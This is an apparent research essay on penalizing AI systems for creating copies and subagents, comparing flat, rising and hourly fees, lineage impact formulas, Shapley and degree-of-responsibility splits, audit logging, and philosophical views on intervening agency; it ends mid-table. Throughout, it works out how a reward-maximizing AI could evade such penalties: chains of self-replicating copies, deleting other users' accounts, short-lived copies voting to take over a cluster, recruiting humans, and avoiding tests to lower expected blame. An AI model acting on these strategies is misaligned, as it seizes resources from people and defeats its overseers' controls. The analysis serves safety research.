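Suppose the AI in the cluster earns reward in proportion to the capacity that it and its copies control, and that the whole cluster would be worth 1,000 points to it. Suppose also that R doesn't register the copying. With *n* copies, the AI gains

G(n) = 1000(1 + n)/(101 + n) = 1000 − 100,000/(101 + n).

One more copy adds about 100,000/(101 + n)², which shrinks as *n* grows. The AI stops when the next copy would bring in less than the fee. Setting this amount equal to w gives

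n = √(100,000/w) − 101,

and if the result is negative, the AI makes no copies.

| Fee per copy | Copies | The people's joint share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 899 | 10% |
| 1 | 215 | 32% |
| 10 | 0 | 99% |

The first copy is worth 9.7 points, so a penalty of 10 points prevents it and every later one. Below that level, the people's share grows with the square root of the penalty, so the designer has to quadruple the penalty to double that share.

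To choose w, the designer has to know how much the AI gains. If the whole cluster is worth K points to the AI, the fee that leaves people a share *s* is

w = s²K/100.

Leaving people half the cluster requires a penalty of K/400 per copy, or 2.5 points when K is 1,000. But suppose the designer believes that K is 1,000 and sets the penalty at 10 to be safe, when K is really 100,000. The AI then makes 899 copies despite the penalty. A designer could easily underestimate K, because a capable AI may find uses for computing time that nobody else has thought of. *Low impact agency* makes a similar point about penalty weights in general, noting that the AI may foresee long-term effects of its actions that its designers don't.

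In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the number of prey varied from 20 to 80 while the penalty for creating another predator stayed at 10. The predators learned to create few others when prey was scarce and many when it was plentiful, and they did about as well as the best fixed-size team at each level of prey. This makes for an efficient team, but it is much less reassuring as a safety measure, because the penalty restrains the AI least when the most resources are available.

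Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on u would help. If the AI's reward stops at 100 points, eleven copies are enough to reach the limit, and the AI has no reason to make a twelfth, however low the fee is. The people then keep 89%. But the designer has to set the limit close to what the task requires.

A designer who doesn't know K could also start with a high penalty and lower it slowly. This works quite well in the cluster because each copy is worth less to the AI than the one before, so the number of copies rises gradually as the penalty falls. At a penalty of 9, the AI makes four copies and the people still have 95%, so somebody can notice the copies and stop lowering the penalty.

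The fee has a different effect when copies can vote. Suppose the cluster's users elect an administrator, and winning the election is worth 1,000 points to the AI. It needs 100 copies to win, which give it 101 votes against the people's 100. It makes all 100 if the fee per copy is below 10 points, and none if the fee is higher. This is the sudden jump from inaction to dangerous behavior that Armstrong and Levinstein warned of, and lowering the fee in smaller steps wouldn't prevent it. Adjusting the fee automatically after each harm, as in *Calibrating Conservatism*, would raise it only after the AI had won.

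### Flat fees, rising fees and limits

The designer could penalize each copy more than the last, for example 0.1 points for the first, 0.2 for the second and so on. The table compares this with a flat penalty and a fixed limit, all three set to allow 46 copies if the whole cluster is worth 1,000 points.

| Rule | Cluster worth 1,000 | Cluster worth 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 4.6 | 46 copies, people keep 68% | 1,373 copies, people keep 7% |
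| Rising fee of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 … | 46 copies, people keep 68% | 399 copies, people keep 20% |
| Limit of 46 copies | 46 copies, people keep 68% | 46 copies, people keep 68% |

A wrong guess does less harm under the rising fee than under the flat one, and the limit doesn't depend on the guess at all. But a limit forbids the 47th copy even when that copy would be extremely useful. Designers can combine limits and fees, as Sharma and colleagues did with their maximum of ten. Ray, in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, likewise models a system designer who chooses both the size of a team of AI agents and the rewards and penalties they respond to.

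A rising penalty works only if the AI and its copies share one schedule. If the penalty starts again at 0.1 for each copy, the AI can make one copy, which makes one copy of its own, and so on. Each copy in the chain then adds a penalty of only 0.1, and the result is the same 899 copies as with a flat penalty of 0.1.

Penalties that level off are even worse. *RetroAgent* (2026), a system that plans how to synthesize chemicals, penalizes calls to a model this way. The first 20 calls carry no penalty, and each further call adds 0.02, up to a total of 0.3. This is sensible for discouraging a wasteful search, but the penalty reaches its maximum at 35 calls. If it applied to creating agents, a system could create any number beyond the 35th without further penalty.

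### Charging once or by the hour

A design can penalize an AI once for creating an agent, or continuously for as long as the agent runs. If the gain in the cluster is measured over one week, a penalty of 0.06 points an hour comes to 10.08 points a week for each copy, which is enough to prevent all lasting copies. The two methods treat other cases very differently.

| | Fee of 10 per creation | Charge of 0.06 per agent-hour |
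|---|---|---|
| 899 copies that run for a week | 8,990 | 9,062 |
| 300 helpers that run for ten minutes each | 3,000 | 3 |
| 899 copies that run for four seconds each, to vote | 8,990 | 0.06 |

The hourly penalty is much better for ordinary helpers, but it is useless in an election, where the AI could gain 899 votes for a penalty of only 0.06 points. The same problem would arise with anything else an institution hands out per head at a single moment, such as a one-off grant.

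Each method also affects what the AI does with an agent that already exists. A one-time penalty for creating an agent gives the AI a reason to leave an idle helper running, since creating a replacement would add another 10 penalty points. An hourly penalty gives it a reason to shut helpers down promptly. Prompt shutdown is usually welcome, but it would be a serious drawback if the helpers had interests of their own, as Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might.

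### Weighting agents by what they can do

A penalty that treats a spelling checker and a research agent alike seems crude, and a designer might penalize the more capable agent more heavily. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *COLLATOR* to save computing costs. They trained a model to design a team of agents for each question it receives. Compared with text processed by an agent with 14 billion parameters, text processed by one with 7 billion counts half as much, and text processed by one with 32 billion counts twice as much.

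Weighting new agents by parameter count could backfire in the cluster. Every account there gets the same share regardless of what runs on it, so an AI whose penalty depended on the size of the new models would register the smallest ones it could find. Parameter count is also only a rough measure of ability.

Armstrong outlined a more direct measure in *Tackling the subagent problem*. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others. The AI will be asleep when somebody announces the right door, so it programs a robot to act for it. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. Adding guards whom the robot has to outwit would separate more capable robots from less capable ones. Armstrong hoped a scale like this could define a subagent, but thought it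 would probably fail on its own.

Weighting by resources requires a choice between two measures. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures the work of a group of research agents both as the sum of all their steps and by the longest branch, which determines how long the main agent has to wait. Ten helpers that take five steps each do 50 steps of work, but the longest branch has five. The longest branch is a reasonable guide to speed, but a population penalty based on it would not increase with the number of parallel copies, so 899 copies working side by side would be penalized no more than one.

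### Deleting agents to make room for copies

The formula for A is flawed because it compares two totals, which lets an AI offset the copies it makes by removing other agents. If it makes ten copies and deletes ten colleagues' accounts, N equals N₀ and the penalty is zero. It could also block the registration form when ten new colleagues are due to join. They would be users in the baseline but not in the actual world, so the AI could make ten copies without penalty.

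A penalty of w(N − N₀), which can go below zero, would be worse because it rewards the AI for every agent it removes. With w = 10, an AI that deleted the other 100 users would gain 1,000 points and the capacity they had been using. Using the absolute value, |N − N₀|, would remove this reward but would still let deletions cancel out copies.

One repair is to count additions and removals separately:

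w × (agents present only in the actual world) + v × (agents present only in the baseline),

where v is the fee for each missing agent. The ten copies then cost 10w and the ten missing colleagues cost 10v, with no cancelling.

This works for a list of accounts over a few weeks, but it would fail for people over a generation. *Low impact agency* observes that lifting a finger can alter the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so cause a different child to be born. Almost anything the AI did would eventually change who was born, and the formula would count each change as one person added and another missing.

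If the baseline N₀ is the number of agents when the AI started, every baby and every new company since then raises the penalty. This gives the AI a reason to discourage both, which is the interference problem again. The inaction baseline removes that reason, but the AI is still penalized when it helps a couple through fertility treatment or helps somebody open a bakery, because the child and the business wouldn't have existed without it.

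If a designer exempts agents that people choose to create, the AI could persuade people to found companies and offer to run them. The designer could instead ignore the baseline and record the agents that the AI itself starts. That avoids the problems with births and cancelling, but the designer must then decide how to treat agents that the AI's copies start.

### Getting more power without paying

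Suppose the penalty applies only to copies the first AI makes itself. It makes one copy, and that copy makes the other 898 without penalty. If the first AI values the capacity of the whole group, it gains 890 points, so no penalty below 890 would deter it. The original formula penalizes the first AI for all 899 copies, so a penalty of 10 per copy is enough.

Dividing the penalty for a new agent among the existing agents can also weaken it. Sharma and colleagues split the penalty for each new predator equally among the living ones. In a group of 100 agents that each maximized only its own score, an agent would bear a hundredth of the penalty for the next copy.

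One way to include later generations is to penalize each decision for the cost of everything that follows from it. *E³-Orch* (2026) does this when it trains a system to assign work to agents, but it compares each decision's cost with the average for the alternatives the system tried. If all the alternatives involved hundreds of agents, a plan with hundreds of agents would receive no penalty.

Even a penalty that covers every descendant doesn't apply to agents that already exist. Suppose the AI persuades or pays 50 of the 100 people to run its jobs from their own accounts. The cluster still has 101 users, but the AI now controls half of the capacity. Armstrong's early post *The subagent problem is really hard* raises the question of whether an employee, a "seduced human" or a corporation counts as a subagent. Penalizing copies also makes recruiting existing agents more attractive.

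An AI can also make itself bigger. This wouldn't help inside the cluster, where each account gets the same share, but in a market for computing time one large agent can buy as much as 900 small ones. A population penalty stays at zero no matter how large that agent grows, whereas AUP would penalize the growth.

Armstrong suggested measuring influence instead of counting agents. *Detecting agents and subagents* defines an agent as the part of the world that, at a given moment, would be most valuable to know about or change for somebody who wanted to gather resources. On this definition, an AI that recruited half the users would look important even though the number of users hadn't changed. The AI might try to hide by spreading its influence over many subagents, so Armstrong would look for a strong central influence that suddenly disperses. A commenter replied that this defines powerful things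 rather than agents, but that may be an advantage here. Armstrong called the idea very preliminary, and it requires predictions about the whole future that nobody can make.

He also saw a weakness in restricting only influence. Most low-impact methods allow subagents to exist as long as they don't do much. If the definition of influence had a loophole, those subagents could exploit it. This is an argument for also penalizing the number of agents, even if the count is rough.

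### What a fee would cost in useful work

Developers sometimes reward the use of more agents instead of penalizing it. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model with a bonus for running subagents in parallel, which it gradually reduced during training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Kimi K2.5 can start up to 100 subagents, and K2.6 up to 300. A penalty of 10 points per subagent would total 3,000 points for a job that used all 300.

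For many jobs the loss would be modest. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave AI agents whole programs to build, with or without permission to use subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and made each run 2.6 to 3.8 times as expensive. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. Subagents did save time on some tasks. In one set, runs with subagents passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17% for a single agent.

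Subagents helped more on hard tasks, where they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Lyu and colleagues recovered 6.7 of those points with a single agent by adding a one-sentence instruction to examine the original program thoroughly before trying to rebuild it. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents added only 2.8 points. A penalty that discouraged subagents would therefore have lowered scores less with the newer model, at least for this kind of work.

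The useful number of helpers may often be small. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight members. A designer could exempt the first ten helpers from the penalty, though that would also let the AI make ten copies in the cluster without penalty. Exempting very brief helpers wouldn't be enough, because *AgentSpawn* (2026) estimates that starting a helper is worthwhile only when its task would take a single agent more than 15 minutes.

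A moderate penalty can discourage agents from creating helpers they don't need while still letting them create the ones they do. In another of Sharma and colleagues' games, an agent has to reach a goal beyond a wall. If a gate in the wall is open, the agent can walk through alone, but if it is closed, the only route leads through puddles that take two agents to cross. Reaching the goal added 10 points to the score, and creating a helper subtracted 1. The agents learned to create a helper only when the gate was closed.

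Setting the penalty too high makes the system perform worse. Chen and colleagues' reward penalizes the number of agents, the links between them and the depth of the chain. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.1 changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on three sets of test questions. Doubling it again, to 0.2, lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points.

A fee charged only on accounts, votes and other per-head claims would avoid most of this drawback. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the subagents worked in the same container and on the same files as the main agent, so a fee on accounts wouldn't have affected them. The fee would still apply to each of the 899 copies in the cluster, including those that run for only four seconds to cast a vote.

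## Charging a created agent's effects to its creator

A population penalty applies to every agent an AI adds, whatever that agent does. Attribution instead penalizes the AI for the agent's effects, so a helper that reads a few files and stops would add almost nothing to its creator's penalty.

The designer has to decide how much of a created agent's effect to charge to its creator. Suppose A makes B, B makes C, and C causes 12 points of harm. Suppose also that there would have been no harm if A or B had created nothing, or if C had not acted.

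### Three formulas

One approach compares the actual world with a world in which the creation never happened, and charges the creator for the whole difference:

Charge(A) = E[H | A makes B] − E[H | A doesn't make B].

H is the harm and E is the expected value. In the chain, A's charge is 12 − 0 = 12. B's decision to make C also made a difference of 12, as did C's own act, so applying the formula to all three gives total charges of 36 points for 12 points of harm.

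*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how to break such a difference into parts. In its simulated hospital, a clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at one particular step. Of this effect, 46% passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 54% through changes in the patient's condition. A designer could use the same method to separate the effects of B's choices from the direct effects of creating B, such as the electricity used.

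The second formula treats the creator and all its descendants as one actor and measures what they could achieve together. For AUP it would be

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i^L(s, a) − Q_i^L(s, ∅)|,

where L is the whole lineage and Q_i^L is the best result it could get if every member pursued auxiliary goal i. This closes the gap that lets a creator escape an indexical measure by giving up control. Both versions divide the penalty by what the AI could have achieved anyway, so they measure proportional change. An AI that made 899 independent copies at once scored 0.9 under ordinary AUP, because it lost nine tenths of its own share of the cluster. Its lineage goes from 0.99% of the cluster to 90%, a gain of 89.9 times the starting share, so the new score is 89.9, the same as for copies it controls.

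It isn't always clear what a created agent "could" do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong considers adding the subagent's ability to the penalty in this way. But a subagent programmed to go straight past the red button can't turn towards it, just as his rolling boulder can't. The formula also doesn't account for whether the agents would cooperate. An AI that built a subagent to restrain it would incur the same penalty as one that built an equally capable ally.

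The third formula divides the harm among the agents in the chain. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result:

φ_i = Σ_J [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] · (v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J)).

Here n is the number of agents, and the sum runs over every group J that leaves out agent i. The quantity v(J) is the probability of the bad outcome, or the expected harm, if the agents in J do what they actually did and all the others do their best to prevent it. The formula averages how much v rises when agent i joins, over every possible order of adding the agents one at a time.

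In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

| Cars that do what they actually did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (both brake) | 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's share is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The first car's share is larger because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88. The method assigns the other 0.12 to neither car, since that is the risk that would have remained even if both had braked.

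In the chain A, B, C, the harm is 12 if all three act and 0 otherwise. Each agent adds 12 only when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so each is charged the average, 4.

### Longer chains

The equal split adds up correctly, but it reduces the originator's charge with every link the originator adds. In a chain of twelve agents, it charges A only 1 point. Another natural rule charges C in full, its creator half as much, and so on up the chain. That rule is worse because each added link halves A's charge.

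| Rule | A pays in a chain of 3 | Total | A pays in a chain of 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ancestor pays in full | 12 | 36 | 12 | 144 |
| Equal (Shapley) split | 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Half as much per generation | 3 | 21 | 0.006 | 24 |

Suppose A would gain 3 points from C's act. Under the equal split, A rejects the plan in a chain of three, because its share of the harm is 4. With five agents its share is 2.4, and it goes ahead. The smaller share helps an originator that cares only about its own score, but not a lineage whose members all care about the total harm, which is still 12. Mu and Najib work out stable strategies for agents that weigh their own share of responsibility against their own reward, and such agents do better with a longer chain.

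The Shapley value assigns nothing to an agent that couldn't have changed the outcome, so A can't reduce its share by passing the job through nine fixed scripts. To reduce it, A would need intermediaries that could have refused. However, an AI might build intermediaries that are able to refuse but certain not to.

The discount depends much more on the number of generations of copies than on the number of copies. In the cluster, 899 copies reduce the people's capacity by 89 percentage points. If the first AI makes every copy itself, and each copy could have declined its account, the AI's Shapley share is about 73 of those points. If each copy makes the next one instead, the first AI's share is about 3, even though the copies and the loss are the same.

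Charging every ancestor in full removes the discount, but it appears to count the harm three times. In a reward function this may not matter, because nobody receives the points that the agents lose. Each agent does need to weigh the harm and the benefit on the same scale. Suppose C's act causes a harm of 12 and a benefit of 20. If each agent's reward includes the full harm and the full benefit, each has a net gain of 8 and the job rightly goes ahead. If they split the benefit but are each charged the full harm, each gains less than 7 and loses 12, so none of them will do a job that was worth doing.

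Triple counting does matter when the charges are real money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes passing a single loss along a chain of contracts, with each agent answering for the whole task it accepted, even if a subcontractor is at fault. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's mistake costs A $12, A recovers the $12 from B, which can then try to recover it from C. Adding agents to the chain doesn't reduce the amount owed, but the scheme requires agents that can pay.

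One proposal for very long chains of created agents is to add "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. An AI that wanted to avoid being charged would have a reason to place an agent there that loses nothing by accepting liability.

### Degree of responsibility

The chain was an easy case because every link was necessary. Suppose instead that two AIs each start a helper that crashes the cluster's scheduler, and that either helper would have been enough. Removing either helper alone would not have prevented the crash, so the first formula charges neither AI.

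Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that handles such cases:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1).

The number k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this agent's act. If no such changes could make the outcome depend on the act, the act has a degree of 0. For each of the two helpers, k is 1 because the other helper would have to be absent, so the degree is 1/2.

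Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his supporters could have reversed the result alone, so each has degree 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a larger election won 1001–0, it is 1/501.

These degrees needn't add up to 1. In the chain A, B, C, every link is decisive, so each has degree 1 and is charged 12, as under the first formula.

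Awkwardly, the measure lets the AI lower each copy's responsibility by making far more copies than it needs. When the cluster's users elect an administrator, an AI with 100 copies wins by 101 votes to 100, and every vote on its side has degree 1. With 899 copies it wins by 900 to 100. In that case, 399 other votes on its side would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each has degree 1/400.

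A variant in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) suggests a way to avoid this problem. Mr. B again receives all 11 votes, but one voter controls eight of them and another controls three. The first voter's degree of responsibility is 1. The second's is 1/2, because the second becomes decisive if the first splits the eight votes evenly. By the same reasoning, a creator that controls all 900 votes has degree 1 however large its majority. This calculation requires knowing who controls the copies' votes.

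Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. It gives a voter for the winning side degree 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election, although the voter in the 100–99 election could reasonably say that 99 others helped. They mention the Shapley value as a way to tell these cases apart. Using it would bring back the discount for long chains.

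### Effects nobody foresaw

If a designer applies the first formula to what actually happened, the formula charges A for everything that followed from B's existence, including accidents no one could have predicted. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by separating responsibility from blame. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

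In the chain, suppose that when A made B, it saw a 1% chance that this would lead to the harm of 12. A charge based on blame would be 0.12. An AI that maximizes expected reward already plans this way, since it can only subtract harms it predicts. But this gives A a reason not to find out about possible harms, because an AI that never tests its new agents, and so sincerely expects no harm from them, is charged nothing.

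The remedy is to judge the agent by what it should have known. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it kills patients with high blood pressure is blameless given what she believed, but she bears a great deal of blame if the danger was well documented and she could have checked. To apply this standard to an AI, someone outside it must say which tests a careful creator would have run and estimate their results.

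The lineage formula depends less on this kind of foresight. It charges the creator for what the agents could do, so it can count a dangerous ability even if nobody expects them to use it. But it counts only abilities that matter for the auxiliary goals on its list.

### Agents that learn and change

Suppose B is harmless when A makes it and becomes harmful after a year of learning from its users. The first formula still charges A for all of B's effects, since B would not exist without A. To apply the formula in advance, the designer has to simulate a year of B's experience.

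Working out after the fact what would have happened otherwise is also difficult. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several causal models can fit the same observations and still give different answers, so the calculation needs assumptions that can't be drawn from the observations. Researchers can choose those assumptions in a simulator, but a designer dealing with a real office or market has to defend them.

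If the lineage formula measures B's abilities only at creation, A can keep its penalty low by making a weak agent that learns fast. If the formula keeps measuring them, A may receive a growing penalty for something it can no longer influence.

Dividing the charge among contributors has the familiar problem of dilution. If nine users each taught B something necessary for the harm, there are twelve contributors instead of three, and A's share falls from 4 points to 1. Some people will think A deserves the reduction, because an agent that has changed as much as B makes its own choices. A designer who only wants to limit an AI's influence can charge A in full without rejecting this moral argument about intervening agency.

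### Subagents and people the AI has helped

The AI in the cluster fixes a bug in Ana's program. Ana then runs the program on a huge dataset and brings down the scheduler, causing harm of 12. If the first formula covers only acts of creation, the AI is charged nothing. If it covers every act, the AI is charged 12, or 6 under an equal split. The lineage formula can't be applied until someone decides whether Ana belongs to the lineage.

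An AI has a bad incentive whether or not it is penalized for what people do with its help. The penalty gives it a reason to stop helping them or to supervise them closely. Without the penalty, it has a reason to get people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* tried deleting the do-nothing term from the AUP formula, and concluded that the AI would then want to stop people nearby from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter suggested that the AUP penalty has a loophole because it doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. As an example, the commenter imagined that Alice and Bob have a son, Carl, who breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and societies have developed complicated rules for deciding. The commenter therefore expected that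 a robust impact measure would also have to be complicated and draw on specific facts about its environment.

Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments and that responsibility was "a red herring in impact measurement". He thought the conceptual solution was quite simple.

Turner is right that a safety penalty needn't settle who deserves blame. A designer could charge Alice and Bob for the whole vase without asking how much of it was Carl's fault. But the designer would still have to know that Carl is their son, and not a neighbor's child they had only slightly influenced. Turner's revised formula didn't remove this difficulty, since he largely accepted that Armstrong's subagents could get around the formula.

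Creation leaves more evidence than influence. Someone can look for the command that started B, but there may be no comparable event that made Ana the AI's instrument. Attribution is therefore more workable for software agents than for people, if someone keeps the records.

### What people can trace today

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well an AI system's records show who was behind each action. Both refer to a responsibility chain, which runs from the agent that performed the action back to whoever originally asked for it.

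- Attribution completeness is the fraction of relevant actions, such as tool calls and payments, for which an auditor can recover the entire chain.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover, counting back from the agent that acted.

Suppose a person starts A, A makes B, B makes C, and C sends an email. The chain has four links. If the log names only C and B, the email adds two links to the depth calculation and counts as a failure for completeness.

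Average completeness can be high even when a log omits the originator of every action by a created agent. Suppose the log covers 100 actions. A performed 90 of them, all with complete records, and C, the created agent, performed the other ten, with only C and B recorded. Completeness is then 90%.

Nian and colleagues built Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record that nobody can alter unnoticed. They report that it blocked all 48 test attacks, wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But its records show only which agent made the call and in which session, not the full chain of delegation behind the call. Recording that chain across different agent frameworks is one of the paper's open problems.

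The other tool works when the logs are missing. It slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of tokens, the units of text that models produce, to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The tool recovers who wrote each passage and the order of the passages, but not who gave instructions to whom, so it could not identify an AI that started the others but wrote none of the final text.

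Nobody has yet used these measures in a complete audit of a deployed system, and the experiments bear on them only indirectly. The experiments suggest that auditors can identify the last agent in a chain much more reliably than the first, which favors the originator under every formula. If the records for the harm of 12 name only B and C, an equal split charges them 6 each and A nothing. Even a rule that charges every ancestor in full can't charge an unknown one. The simplest fix is for the system to write A's identity into B's record when A starts B, and to copy it into C's record when B starts C. Nian and colleagues note that later analysis cannot recover a field that was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere.

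## Moral responsibility when a created agent makes the choice

A penalty formula can count everything that created agents do against their creator, but few people would blame a mother for a burglary her adult son freely chose to commit. Philosophers disagree about why she is excused and how far the excuse extends. Most of their examples concern someone who provokes or equips a person who already exists. A creator does more than that, because the agent making the choice would not otherwise exist.

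### When someone else's choice comes in between

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the best-known version of the excuse in their book *Causation in the Law*. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes their principle that a "free, deliberate and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The principle applies only if the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it, and the two aren't acting together. If someone relabels a bottle of poison as medicine and a nurse injects it, her act isn't informed, so it doesn't relieve the person who changed the label of responsibility.

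*Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) traces the principle to the idea that only one will can control an act. If B controls what B does, then A doesn't, and the result belongs to B alone. Honoré also argued that people need some limit of this kind to have successes and failures of their own. Otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a student's exam result would equally be the achievement of the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible. In another of the article's examples, a doctor inadvertently helps create a person by negligently failing to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child grows up to commit murder. The murder wouldn't have happened without the doctor's mistake, but the doctor isn't responsible for the victim's death.

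Michael Zimmerman challenged this view in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985). He argued that another person's choice usually reduces our responsibility for the later results of our acts only because other people are often hard to predict and control, which makes those results hard to predict and control too. On his account, a choice that the first person could easily foresee does not excuse them.

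Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, supports a similar conclusion with two cases. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one case, he shoots Mouzone himself, with an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he doesn't.

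Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, because he intended it, foresaw it and caused it in roughly the way he expected. Omar is fully to blame too. For both Blomberg and Zimmerman, one person's blame doesn't shrink when others are also to blame, unlike a penalty that a designer divides along a chain of agents. Blomberg also considers a version in which Stringer lies to Omar. Many people would then hold Stringer responsible, even though he could have predicted Omar's reaction no better than when he told the truth.

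The argument assumes that people can deserve blame for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who rejects this assumption would blame Stringer only for trying to bring about a death. But he tried in both cases, so rejecting the assumption doesn't obviously restore the difference between the two cases.

Hart and Honoré's principle matches how people ordinarily think. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes from psychological experiments that people pick out abnormal events and deliberate choices when they look for causes. This is evidence about how people assign responsibility, but they could be doing it wrongly. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who shared the intuition, admitted that its origin was "a bit mysterious".

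Bazargan-Forward compares two cases in which an employee's carelessness leads to the same property damage. In one, he leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight and a vandal takes it for a ride. In the other, he forgets the parking brake and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. His carelessness seems equally bad in both, but Bazargan-Forward suggests that the vandal, unlike the wind, also wrongs him by using his mistake for a purpose he rejects and so making him liable to pay for the damage. This additional wrong could explain why the vandal's conduct seems so much worse than the employee's, even if her choice doesn't excuse him at all. A creator who wanted the harm couldn't complain of being wronged in this way, because the created agent would not be using the creator's act for a purpose the creator rejects.

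### Removing a barrier and handing over a weapon

The excuse may also depend on what the first person did. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Almost all their opponents disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Philippa Foot distinguished starting or sustaining a harmful chain of events from allowing one to run its course. Enabling harm is hard to place in either category.

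Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Vic, and a fence would stop it. Ruth takes the fence down because she needs its timber to hold up a house about to collapse on three people. In another case, a gunman who wants to kill Vic has the timber, and Ruth gives him a rifle in exchange for it. Both acts seem easier to justify than pushing a boulder at Vic or shooting him to get the timber. The boulder was already rolling when Ruth removed the fence, and the gunman still has to decide to fire the rifle.

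Probability explains part of the difference in the rifle case. If there is a 50% chance that the gunman will shoot and a 60% chance that his shot will kill, Ruth creates a 30% risk of death by giving him the rifle, and he creates a 60% risk by firing it. But Bazargan-Forward points out that the person further back in the causal chain sometimes creates the greater risk. For example, somebody might leave a rifle where an expert marksman will almost certainly find it, but a clumsy stranger might pick it up instead.

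Philosophers disagree about how to classify removing a barrier to harm. Foot and Matthew Hanser count it as morally equivalent to allowing harm. Jeff McMahan, Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow think many such acts are morally no different from doing harm. For McMahan, it matters who provided the protection. If Ruth had been holding the fence up herself, letting go would look like allowing the harm, but if Vic had built the fence, her tearing it down would look much more like killing him. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland use experiments to argue for treating enabling as a third category, with its own consequences for who owes compensation.

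Creating an agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. The boulder was rolling and the gunman wanted Vic dead before Ruth did anything, but a creator can't say that the danger came from somewhere else. In Foot's terms, the creator started the chain of events. The creator's remaining defense is that the created agent made its own choice, and that defense is weaker if the creator also determined what the choice would be.

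### A goddess who plans a killing

The philosopher Alfred Mele described such a creator in his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana, a supremely intelligent being, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so its present state and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. She works out how to arrange atoms into a zygote, or fertilized egg, that will grow into a person who brings about the event, and creates it in a woman named Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a self-controlled adult. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over rationally, judges that a certain act is best and performs it. Blomberg supposes that the act is killing Mouzone.

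Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, the origin of an ordinary person doesn't differ from Ernie's in any way that affects freedom or responsibility.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

The conclusion contradicts compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true.

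In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom defends a related four-case argument. In each case, a man called Plum kills White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility.

| Case | What determines Plum's decision |
|---|---|
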